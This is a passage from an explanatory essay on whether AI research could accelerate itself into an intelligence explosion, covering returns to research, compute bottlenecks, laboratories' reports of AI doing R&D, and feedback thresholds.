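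Ho and Whitfill's estimates are weak evidence that r is above 1 for AI. The central values for the three areas lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the 90 per cent intervals extend below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, since it means twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of their work would be duplicated. The value is possibly this high because compute grew rapidly during the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that historical estimates may attribute to researchers gains that depended on more compute, in which case r would be lower when the hardware stayed fixed.

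The equation can't hold forever, either, because with these numbers it predicts infinite progress after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to push r below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

Full automation is a demanding assumption as well. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and machines did the rest instantly, research would be only ten times as fast, however many copies of the machines were running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates gains in efficiency, which let the same chips do more research, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. This limit makes capability important even in the early stages of an explosion.

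### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI researchers usually have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and experiments use chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, millions of additional AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Tom Davidson sets out this objection and tries to answer it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He uses an equation that economists apply to workers and machinery:

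speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 today, and ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, however many researchers there are and however clever they become.

| ρ | Maximum speed of progress, with today's compute |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
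| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.15 | About 100 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure of about −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon stall.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. Economists typically measured the effect of changing the ratio of workers to machines by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measured the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. AI researchers can also get more out of their chips in ways that a washing-machine factory can't, by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping bad experiments early and using better algorithms so that each experiment needs less compute.

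Davidson argues that experiments close to the size of the largest models have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, and that progress didn't slow. He is answering the objection that only such experiments are reliable. This is a good reply to the claim that they strictly limit progress, though people might have progressed even faster with more of them. He thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because he and the researchers he consulted find a low maximum speed implausible. He puts the chance that software alone will increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10 to 40 per cent.

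Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can readily replace compute, and one below 1 means that compute limits how fast progress can go. With all research compute as the measure, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour could replace compute easily. With the number of frontier-sized experiments that the compute could run as the measure, the estimate was −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

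The results differ because calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. The study had only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of possible frontier-sized experiments the same every year, so they warn that the −0.10 could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, when experiments took 90 per cent of its research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. The study mainly shows how little anyone outside the companies knows, and is weaker evidence for either side.

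Even cheap experiments might not be enough if the best new methods work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. Some real improvements, such as the transformer, work best at scale. That may be partly because developers expected compute to grow and looked for methods that would benefit. If compute had been fixed, they might have found other methods.

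Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. Loosemore and Goertzel compare the problem to asking nine women to produce a baby in one month, though they expect clever experimenters to find shortcuts. An AI training run can take three months or more, which would allow about four new models a year if researchers had to train each one from scratch. They may be able to avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its initial training.

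### What do the laboratories report?

AI companies say their systems already do much of the research. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write and edit entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the report says each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time at choosing the next step in a research project.

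Chan and colleagues report a more direct measure, also from Anthropic. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent earlier in the year. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

OpenAI has reported a steep rise in its use of agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced a company chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

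These numbers are good evidence that researchers rely on AI far more than they did a year ago, but weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes. Lines of code and spending measure effort, and agents can write a lot of code for an experiment from which nobody learns anything. The companies also choose what to measure and publish, and they have products to sell. METR's examination of Anthropic was only a limited exception, and Anthropic redacted parts of it.

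METR also tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1 per cent improvement took a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 worth of work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on the March 2026 record and made only small contributions.

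The contest was a hard place to start because people had already found the easier improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to an apple-picking robot that takes only the low-hanging fruit. It can greatly speed up the start of a harvest but makes little difference to the end. Large gains on a project that nobody has optimised yet are therefore weak evidence that agents can keep improving a well-developed one.

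### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI's help is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would go on speeding up without more people or compute. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the result is above 1:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and total research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. Epoch's index rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, so the condition is met if one more point makes research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

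To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

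Different inputs could change the answer. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the threshold could also be too high. One estimate they list, which includes improvements made after pre-training, has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed it.

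Two of the paper's authors conclude in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that an acceleration could fizzle out in several ways, but that they can't rule out a long and rapid one. Outsiders could estimate the feedback much better if the companies published how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring such reports.

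### How far would the gains reach?

A self-sustaining acceleration could still be short. Suppose a training run spends equal amounts of compute on two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and even infinite efficiency there would only double the efficiency of the run. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because agents are likely to be most useful where a computer can quickly test whether a change worked.

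If the growth continued, AI systems could become faster, more numerous and more capable at the same time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), for example, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden imagine starting with 30,000 AI researchers that match top human experts and think 30 times as fast. A millionfold increase in effective compute might turn them into 30 million much more capable researchers that think 120 times as fast as humans.

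In their example, the extra copies and speed account for a factor of 4,000, which leaves a factor of 250 for better thinking. By the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, 250 times the effective compute adds about 36 points on Epoch's index, or roughly two and a half years of progress at the recent rate. That would be a large gain for a system that already matched the best human experts. We can't tell from the index whether it would amount to strong superhumanity, because no score on it marks the difference between a fast human mind and a deeper one.

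The gain could also be confined to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI research to accelerate. A machine could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while progressing slowly in work that depends on judgement, or in biology, where it would have to wait for experiments on living things. Superintelligence has to cover practically every intellectual field, so an explosion in AI research would produce it only if the gains spread. They might spread if, for example, the machines discovered a way to learn new subjects from very little experience.
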